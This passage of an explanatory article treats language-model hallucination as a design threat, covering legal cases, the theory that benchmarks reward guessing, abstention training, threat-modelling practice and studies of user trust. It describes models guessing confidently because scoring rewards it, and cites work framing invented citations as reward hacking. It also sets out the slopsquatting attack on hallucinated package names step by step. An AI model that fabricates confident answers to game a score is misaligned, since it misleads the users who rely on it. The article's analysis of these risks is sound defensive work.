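# Language model hallucination as a design threat: assessing the risk before choosing an architecture

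## What hallucination, threat modelling and architecture mean here

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build these models into customer service, search, medical records and software development. The models sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, a failure usually called hallucination. In threat modelling, a practice from computer security, a team works out what could go wrong with a system, ideally while the design can still change. A team about to build on a language model can treat false output as one such threat and arrange the model, its data and the people around it accordingly.

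In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The reply was right that the airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, but wrong that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy excluded claims after travel. Both statements had the same courteous tone, and the reply even linked to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied well within the 90 days, and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. But a language model can fail in the same way because of how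 it produces text.

### How a language model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software that runs the model then picks a token, often at random with the likelier tokens favoured, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The loop ends when the pick is a special token that marks the end of the reply. If the reply consists of tokens x₁ to xₙ, its probability, given the user's question, is a product of the separate steps:

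P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose an airline allows 30 days for a claim, and a model has written "Please send us the form within". It might assign a probability of 0.5 to "90", 0.3 to "30" and 0.1 to "60", and spread the rest over other tokens (these numbers are invented). If the software picks the next token in proportion to these probabilities, half of all customers will read "90" and three in ten will read the correct figure. The sentence continues with "days of your flight" whichever number is picked, so it sounds equally polite and certain whether the number is right or wrong.

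The formula has no term for truth. True statements often get high probabilities because the training text contains many of them, which is why models are right as often as they are. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise says that statistical prediction can produce accurate and consistent output as well as inaccurate or inconsistent output. The reasons it so often produces the second kind involve the training data and what developers reward.

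In the invented example, the model's probabilities were spread over several deadlines, which might have served as a warning, but the customer never sees them. A model can also generate hedges ("I believe", "as far as I know"), but the same loop picks those tokens, and someone has to test whether they appear more often before errors. Many current systems generate a long stretch of working or run a web search before replying, and the results become part of the text so far. This can make the right number much more likely without making a wrong one look any different.

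### False about the world, or false to the documents

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The definition covers two failures that need different remedies.

A factual error is a false statement about the world. The Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an entry in a register of AI incidents that draws on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes one. A company in New South Wales wanted to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of imported fireworks and asked ChatGPT how to lodge the application. ChatGPT gave an email address that did not exist. The company sent its application there a day before the deadline, received no notice that delivery had failed, and lost the right to a review.

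An output is unfaithful if the documents given to the model contradict it or do not support it, whether or not it is true. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a news article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary stating that the regulator rejected it. Anyone can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article, without knowing anything about vaccines.

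That summary is also false about the world, but either failure can occur without the other. A model given last year's fare policy may repeat the old deadline perfectly. The answer is then faithful to its source but wrong for the customer, and the fault lies with whoever maintains the documents. A model may also add to its summary of the policy a correct fact that the policy does not contain. This does not harm a customer, but a hospital or court that needs every statement to be traceable to a record could not allow it. A check that compares output with documents will flag the correct addition and pass the outdated deadline, so a team has to know which failure it is worried about before it buys or builds a check.

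### The names for the failure

NIST uses "confabulation", which it defines as the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content that may mislead users. Its definition also includes output that diverges from the input or contradicts something the model generated earlier in the same context, so it is slightly broader than factual error and unfaithful output combined. People have looked for other words because of a complaint that NIST describes in a footnote. Some commenters said that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to a machine, and that doing so is itself a risk. The security consultant Adam Shostack (2026) similarly treats the word "hallucination" as a symptom of the habit of seeing models as thinking beings in *PHANTOM-B*, his list of threats for systems that call language models. The complaint is fair, but it applies to "confabulation"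 too, since neurologists use that word for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented events.

Shostack also writes that language models are "always hallucinating", because every answer comes from the same prediction engine. This is right about the mechanism, and it corrects the idea that hallucination comes from a separate faulty part that a developer could remove. But it is a poor definition for a risk assessment, which has to count hallucinations separately from other outputs.

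OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has renamed the relevant entry in its list for language model applications. In an earlier edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM09* was called "Overreliance" and focused on people and systems that trust erroneous output without confirming it. The 2025 version, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, treats the false content itself as the threat. It describes hallucination as one major cause of misinformation, alongside biased training data and incomplete information, so the two terms are not interchangeable. OWASP also cites the Air Canada case as an example of a model's factual inaccuracy, which is more than the tribunal established.

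Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Its definition now also covers output credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action, as well as a human decision. The security vendor Invicti quotes the new edition as saying that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". An agent is a system in which a model's output triggers steps such as sending an email or changing a record.

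### Four questions

A threat model is a structured account of what a team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it and whether that is enough. Most current practice organises the work around four questions, which Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, sets out in this wording:

1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system.
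2. "What can go wrong?" It lists the threats.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" It settles on a response to each threat.
4. "Did we do a good job?" It looks back at both the analysis and the fixes.

He defends the exact wording at some length. He argues, for instance, that a team asking "What are we building?" is tempted to analyse the whole system, including the finished parts, when it should focus on the part it is designing now.

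Teams usually answer the first question with a diagram of the system's parts and the data that flows between them. Stellar's guidance for software developers, *How do we model threats?*, also asks them to mark areas of control and the places where the design assumes one part can trust another. A trust boundary is a line drawn at such a place, where data passes from a part that may be wrong or hostile to a part that will rely on it. In an airline's assistant, one boundary runs between the model's reply and the customer who reads it. If software issues refunds based on the reply, a second, more important boundary runs between the model and the payment system.

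For the second question, security guides tend to focus on attackers. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* refers to malicious actors, but it also defines a threat more broadly, as an action that can cause harm. Stating a wrong deadline fits the broader definition even when no attacker is involved.

One thing that can go wrong is over-reliance, which means that a reader accepts a model's output when checking it would have shown it to be wrong. While teaching, Shostack saw a student judge a model-drawn diagram to be "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed. The term leaves open who was at fault. In the fireworks case, the company had asked a general-purpose chatbot, and the commissioner blamed it for relying on the chatbot without sufficient verification. Moffatt had asked the airline's own chatbot, and the Canadian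 tribunal found his reliance reasonable, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of an airline's website is accurate and another is not.

A team can answer the third question in four ways, by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it. An airline could mitigate the risk of a wrong deadline by having a program compare every date in a reply with the policy. It could eliminate that risk by displaying the policy's own text whenever a question concerns bereavement fares, so that the model never generates a deadline. It could accept the risk and pay the occasional claim, or transfer part of it to an insurer. Air Canada later argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

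### Measuring whether the job is good enough

Answering the last question requires numbers. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* phrases it as "Did we do a good enough job?", and what counts as "good enough" depends on a standard somebody has set.

A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that are hallucinations, and it is meaningless without a stated denominator. In an invented example, customers ask an assistant 1,000 questions in a month. The assistant abstains on 200, either declining to answer or saying it does not know. It answers the other 800, with five statements in each answer. Forty answers contain one false statement each. Automatic checks and staff stop 30 of those answers, the other 10 reach customers, and eight customers act on them.

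| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of questions that the system answers | 800 ÷ 1,000 | 80% |
| Hallucination rate per question asked | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Hallucination rate per answer given | 40 ÷ 800 | 5% |
| Hallucination rate per statement | 40 ÷ 4,000 | 1% |
| Escape rate: share of false outputs that pass every check and that someone acts on | 8 ÷ 40 | 20% |

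A vendor could honestly advertise 1%, 4% or 5%, but none of these figures measures harm. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen design and its checks are in place. If each of the eight customers loses C$650, roughly what Moffatt won in damages before interest and fees, the residual risk is about C$5,200 per thousand questions. An average like that can hide a rare and much larger loss.

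Abstention helps only if the system declines the right questions, which depends on calibration. Calibration is how closely the system's stated or measured confidence matches how often its answers are right. About nine in ten of the answers a well-calibrated system gives with 90% confidence are correct. A badly calibrated system may decline easy questions and answer the ones it gets wrong.

### What counts as an architecture decision

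Architecture is the arrangement of model, data sources, tools, checks and people that produces an output and acts on it. The architectural decisions that matter for false output are where the facts come from, what checks them, and who or what may act on them.

Architecture here includes where a system gets its facts, how its answers are checked and who or what has authority to act on them. In closed-book answering, the model relies on what it learned in training, without documents or search. With retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, software fetches documents and adds them to the text the model continues from. Checks range from a program that looks up a date in a table to a second model or a trained employee. Authority to act may rest with the customer, a staff member who approves each refund, or software that pays refunds automatically. Architecture also includes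 the controls that Steve Wilson, founder of the OWASP list, called for when the 2026 edition came out. He urged builders to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what systems can access, decide and do (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

The wording of a prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, is a smaller decision than the architecture, and in most systems so is the choice of model. A developer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon and swap one model for another behind the same interface, though either change calls for fresh tests. Architecture is harder to change because other things come to depend on it. Shostack compares threat modelling to the carpenter's rule of measuring twice and cutting once. When a team changes an interface, a file format or even a log message that other software uses, the cost spreads to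 everything connected to it, and a team that discovers a risk late has fewer choices left. He argues this from long practice and gives no cost figures, but the airline's case illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the assistant has been issuing refunds by itself for a year, and the airline decides that a person must approve each one. It now needs a queue, a screen for reviewers, staff on every shift, new records for the auditors and a new promise to customers about waiting times. If the airline had decided this when it first sketched the system, it could have changed the design by adding one box between the model and the payment system.

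## Why language models state falsehoods as fact

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) find a separate cause of hallucination in each stage. Pretraining produces errors because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Post-training fails to remove these errors because the usual tests give no credit for answering "I don't know". Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

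### Good predictors make things up

The first half of the theory grew out of a result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The paper uses the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should give such sentences some probability, because people often write them. But a program that generates text with the same probabilities will produce many reports of lunches, and nearly all of them will be false, since there are far more possible lunches than real ones. Pretraining optimises a model for prediction, so a model that predicts well will make things up when it is used to generate text.

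Kalai and Vempala make this precise with a version of calibration for generated statements. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. They then use an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next mention in fresh text has a 20% chance (200 ÷ 1,000) of concerning somebody new. A calibrated model has to match this rate, so about a fifth of its birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays were not in its training text. It has no information about those dates, so it will get nearly all of them wrong.

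The model may have memorised all 200 of the facts that appear once, but their share still matters because it indicates how many facts of the same kind the training text left out. The argument assumes that every statement in the training text is true, so cleaning the data would not remove this source of error.

### From generating text to classifying it

The 2023 result covered only arbitrary facts, and it left out both the user's question and the option of saying "I don't know". The 2025 paper includes both and extends the argument to other kinds of error, by showing that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. The argument has four steps:

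1. Divide the plausible replies to a question into valid ones, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid.
2. Set up a yes/no test, "Is it valid?". Half of its items come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model to take the test. If it gives a reply a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, classify the reply as valid. Otherwise classify it as an error.
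4. Compare the share of test items that it misclassifies with the share of errors in the text that it generates.

The comparison gives a lower bound:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to replies above the threshold and the share of such replies in real text.

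The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can fail the test. If it accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents each error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates that error at least twice as often as the test presents it. If the classifier rejects a valid reply, the model gave that reply too little probability. A calibrated model gives its low-probability replies the same total probability as they have in real text. Valid replies account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors make up the rest.

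A birthday that never appears in the training text shows how tight the bound can be. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that real text of this kind always gives a date. With no reason to prefer one, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid items, which makes a misclassification rate of 50%. No reply is above the threshold, so δ is zero:

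error rate ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 99.5%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%. The bound is much weaker when there are few ways to be wrong. For a true/false question, |V|/|E| is at least 1, so the bound rules out no error rate. The paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The bound depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it so. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to text that people actually wrote. If scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce that penalty, training has not finished, and δ equals the reduction in the penalty per unit of scaling. Post-training has other goals and can make δ larger. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and less well calibrated afterwards.

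A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. It is badly calibrated as a model of language, but that wouldn't matter to its users. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

### Putting a number on the once-seen facts

For arbitrary facts in general, the authors combine the bound with the Good–Turing estimate. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

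error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. The authors' own illustration is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms take a little off that. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million examples the third term alone is 0.118 and the bound drops below 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a very large training set. The theorem also has an upper half: some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in the 100-million case. The once-seen share is therefore close to the best that a calibrated model can do as well as a floor.

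Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of monofacts, Kalai and Vempala's word for facts that appear once in the training data. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, which is consistent with the δ term. Because the models were small and the facts simple, the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a commercial chatbot's error it explains.

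Facts that appear only once in the training text do not explain every hallucination. Titles of books and articles appear on publishers' sites, in catalogues and in other people's reference lists, so few of them should appear only once. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. They give the same explanation for errors in counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. A related model that spelled the word out first got the right answer. Errors in the training text, and questions unlike anything in it, cause further mistakes.

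### Why guessing survives post-training

A developer could in principle train a base model to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar birthdays. The second half of the theory concerns the scores by which developers choose between models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. For a birthday about which the model has no information, the expected scores are:

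Guess a date: (1/365 × 1) + (364/365 × 0) ≈ 0.003 points
Reply "I don't know": 0 points

Over 3,650 birthday questions, a model that guesses will on average get ten right and make 3,640 false statements, yet it will rank above a model that always abstains. The paper proves that, under this scoring, guessing beats abstaining at any level of confidence above zero. The ranking reverses if each wrong answer loses three points, because a guess at a birthday is then worth about −2.99 points on average.

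"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks (standard tests that developers use to compare models) and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4, while an otherwise fair reply that contains hallucinations may score 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect in two OpenAI models from 2025, using the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They asked the questions once unchanged and once with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

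| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make your best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make your best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, a leaderboard that counts right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many false statements. With the note, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by about six percentage points and its error rate by 56 points on the same questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, recommends changing how the main benchmarks score answers, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing.

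Human ratings probably add to the incentive that benchmarks create. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the people who rate answers during post-training, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained on their ratings learns the same preference. Language models that grade other models similarly favor long answers, even when those contain errors. If this is right, fixing the benchmarks would not fully solve the problem.

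### What critics dispute

In a talk about the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical". The proof that guessing maximises a score under right-or-wrong grading is hard to dispute, but it cannot settle the empirical question of whether developers' pursuit of such scores is what makes deployed models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point about invented references. A model may produce one because it cannot retrieve the real reference, or because training has rewarded it for never declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. The 2026 study proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure references that exist with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply looks different in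 the two cases.

Another objection is commercial. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that AI companies have little reason to adopt the proposed fix, because it could raise their costs considerably and users who often read "I don't know" may switch to a product that sounds more confident. This prediction about the market doesn't challenge the theory, but if Xing is right, a team that needs a cautious system should expect to add the caution itself.

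*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) instead attributes hallucination to the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, because it is built to produce plausible text and has no part that ties a claim to evidence. If so, better incentives would not be enough. But neither the bound of Kalai and colleagues nor the formal proof that the paper cites in support depends on the model being a transformer. The paper's advice to add an outside check is sensible under either explanation.

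### Must every language model hallucinate?

That proof comes from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that turns any question into an answer in a finite number of steps. It represents the truth as another computable function, which gives exactly one correct answer to each question. A model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, it still answers at least one question incorrectly.

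The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. Imagine a table with a row for every model and a column for every question. The correct answer to the first question is defined to be something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question something other than the second model's, and so on down the diagonal, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to the nth question instead differs from the answers of all the first n models, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More data or a different design doesn't help, because the table already includes every model they could produce.

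The theorem is sound, but it is of very little use to a designer. Its proof defines the truth after the fact so as to contradict the models, which is not how an airline sets its fare policy. The theorem also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong. A model could be wrong on infinitely many questions that the airline's customers will probably never ask, such as those more than a million characters long. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the same formal setting, a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs while the probability of meeting one is arbitrarily close to zero, provided that the training data are good and plentiful enough. The paper concludes that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. This result is also theoretical, and the data required may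 be more than anyone could collect.

Panigrahi (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, uses a different theory to reach a compatible view, that the rate of errors is more informative than whether any occur. In this theory, an algorithm sees examples of an unknown language and has to generate new ones. If the algorithm may make infinitely many errors, but at a rate that falls to zero, it can handle collections of languages that no algorithm limited to a finite number of errors can handle.

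The theorem's treatment of abstention further weakens its practical conclusion. Under its strict definition, any reply except the one correct answer is a hallucination, even "I don't know", which tells a customer nothing false. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world, which is true but does not show that it will be wrong in the actual one. They also state that their main theorem does not apply once a model receives outside knowledge, for instance from a database. They advise against letting an unaided language model make safety-critical decisions. This is good advice, but the measured error rates of real systems support it better than the diagonal argument does.

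### Training and grading models to abstain

If scoring rules encourage guessing, changing them should change what models do. Several groups tested this in 2026 by changing the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" and found, across several models and datasets, that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. This result is the most direct support for the incentive argument so far, because the experiment varied the reward itself.

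The reward for abstaining is hard to set. *KARL* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on factual questions and describes an "abstention trap". The training method generates a group of answers to each question and learns from the differences in their rewards. Early on, when right answers are rare, a fixed reward for abstaining is the easiest to get. Once every answer in the group is an abstention, the rewards are all the same, so learning stops before the model can identify the questions it could have answered.

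Later methods vary the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search before they answer, first estimates the probability p that the model gets a given question right. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 1 − p. Answering therefore earns more on average than abstaining only when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.1, for example, answering earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0.9. The method then adjusts these rewards to correct for too many or too few refusals. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward according to how much the model's own attempts vary. It beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets with no loss of accuracy.

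On the grading side, Kalai and colleagues tested what happens when the question itself states the penalty for an error. They used four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring the remedy reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%, so a developer watching the leaderboard would reject it. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model chose the better of its two answers.)

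In the same experiment, telling the models in the prompt how errors would be penalized did not solve the problem. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of three or nine points per error, all four had negative scores without the remedy, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Which facts are at risk

The theory indicates where errors will be most common, but it does not predict the error rate of a particular product. The table applies the theory to the airline's assistant.

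| Kind of fact | Example | Risk of a false answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often repeated | The capital of a destination country | Low | The training text contains it many times |
| Rare and arbitrary | The claim deadline for one type of fare | High | Few mentions, and no pattern from which to infer it |
| Recent | A baggage fee that changed last week | High | The change came after training |
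| Private | A customer's booking reference | High | It was never in the training text |
| Supplied in the input | The deadline, when the fare policy accompanies the question | Lower | The answer is there to copy and to check |

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, so a team cannot count how often a fact appears in it. The team can instead ask how many independent public pages would state the fact, whether it can be worked out from a rule, and when it last changed. Waiting for a model with more training data may not help with rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

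They also explain why models are less likely to make errors about facts supplied to them. They see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict or add to a text it has been given, because checking against that text can filter out such errors. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this, since errors about supplied text fell more than errors about the world. Some risk remains, because models still add unsupported details to summaries even when told not to. Retrieval can also fail to find the right page. The question then becomes a closed-book one again, and a model whose developers selected it for accuracy is likely to guess.

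## How hallucination differs from an attack and from an ordinary bug

Companies already have security staff who look for attacks, in which somebody deliberately makes a system do harm, and developers who look for bugs, which are mistakes in a program's instructions. Neither routine is well suited to catching a chatbot that guesses a claim deadline, because nobody attacked the chatbot and its software ran as the developers wrote it.

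| | Attack | Ordinary bug | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A person with a motive | A mistake in the code | The model's normal operation |
| Warning sign | Sometimes, such as an unusual login | Often a crash or an error message | Usually none |
| Same input again | Usually works until someone closes the hole | Usually fails again | May come out right or wrong |
| Remedy | Close the hole | Correct the code | Lower the rate and limit the damage |
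| Other copies | Open to the same attack | Have the same bug | Tend to be wrong about the same facts |

Some attacks and bugs have one or two of the properties in the last column. For instance, a mistyped tax rate is a silent bug, and some bugs appear only when two events coincide. Hallucination is arguably a separate class of risk because it has all of these properties at once.

### What the usual routines miss

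Hallucination doesn't require an attacker, since a customer can set it off with an ordinary question. A security team often starts by asking who would attack the system, what they would gain and how hard it would be. If the team can think of no plausible attacker, it can reasonably move on to the next threat, but it can't rule out hallucination this way. How often hallucination occurs depends on what customers ask and how often the model gets those questions right, so passwords, encryption and filters for hostile input don't affect it.

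A hallucination also doesn't crash the software. A booking system rejects a date with a thirteenth month, but a language model's reply with the wrong deadline is a well-formed sentence that arrives on time. Software that monitors errors and response times therefore records a success. A developer can find a mistyped tax rate by reading the code, but can't find the wrong deadline that way because no line of the model's code contains it.

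Bugs are easiest to fix when a developer can reproduce them. Suppose that an airline's assistant gives the wrong deadline 2% of the time because the software picks tokens partly at random. A tester who asks 20 times has about a 67% chance of seeing only right answers (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error. If 10,000 customers ask, about 200 will get the wrong deadline. The airline can remove most of the variation by making the software always pick the most likely token. But if that token is the wrong number, every customer who words the question that way will get the wrong deadline.

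When developers find an ordinary bug, they correct the code and add a test to catch it if it returns. They can also correct a single hallucination, for instance by giving the model the right fare policy, but this does not fix wrong answers that nobody has reported. Retraining the model changes many answers, and some may get worse. These limits apply to systems that answer open questions, not to programs that only look up answers in a fixed list.

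Copies of an ordinary program also share its bugs, so for the last property it is more useful to compare the assistant with the people it replaces. If each of 100 call-centre workers has a 5% chance of misremembering the deadline, about five will give out the wrong date, and sooner or later a customer who calls twice will hear two different answers. A hundred conversations with one model all depend on the same probabilities. If these strongly favour the wrong date, nearly all hundred customers will hear it, and asking again will rarely expose the mistake.

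This also makes a second copy of the model a poor check on the first. If two checkers each got 5% of answers wrong independently, both would be wrong on 0.25%. If the second copy repeated half of the first one's errors, both would be wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many.

### How an attacker can exploit an invented name

Although hallucination needs no attacker, an attacker can exploit it without touching the system that produced it. Programmers build software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI (for the Python language) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone can upload a package under a name that nobody has taken. Models that write code sometimes call for packages that do not exist, which makes possible an attack known as slopsquatting:

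1. The attacker asks a popular model many ordinary programming questions and notes the package names that it invents.
2. The attacker registers one of these names and uploads malicious code under it.
3. A developer elsewhere asks the same model a similar question and gets the same invented name.
4. The developer, or a coding agent working alone, installs the package, and the malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

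A hallucinated package name is fairly harmless until an attacker registers it, because trying to install the package fails with an error message. Once the attacker registers the name, that error, the only warning of this kind of hallucination, no longer appears. The attack also depends on different copies of a model inventing the same name, since an attacker can't use a name that a model invents only once.

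*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples generated by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models called for did not exist, and 21.7% of those from openly available models. The samples contained 205,474 distinct invented names. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur reliably by repeating prompts.

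In a test the same year, the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under a name that models repeatedly hallucinated. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The count does not show how many downloads resulted from a model's suggestion, but Lanyado also found the name in installation instructions that a large company had published.

The models in these tests are several generations old, so the percentages are not estimates for a current coding agent. A much lower rate could still matter to a heavy user. If a company's agents call for 50,000 packages a month and one name in 1,000 is invented, attackers have 50 chances a month. A team can measure its own rate by looking up every name in the registry, but the lookup will not protect the team, because a name that an attacker has registered looks like any other package.

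### Whether readers notice

A reader might catch a wrong answer that the software doesn't flag. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers, in most cases with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions from academic exams and trivia quizzes so that the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

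The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Readers scored 59% to 60% with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' own probabilities, which readers never saw, scored 75% to 78%. Those probabilities contained some of the information that would have helped readers, but the explanations did not convey it.

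Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers gave answers that began with "I am not sure" a lower probability of being correct. Their estimates were more accurate in the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, but they did not choose better answers, probably because few of them knew enough to do so. The benefit of matching the wording to the model's confidence also depends on how accurate that confidence is. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average, and most of all on hard tasks.

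Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now old and did not let participants look up the trivia answers. Newer experiments let people talk to a model over several rounds. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then had them discuss five with an assistant. In one experiment with 420 students, the assistant was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to that answer after a conversation.

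| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students learned the right answer each time | Students got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

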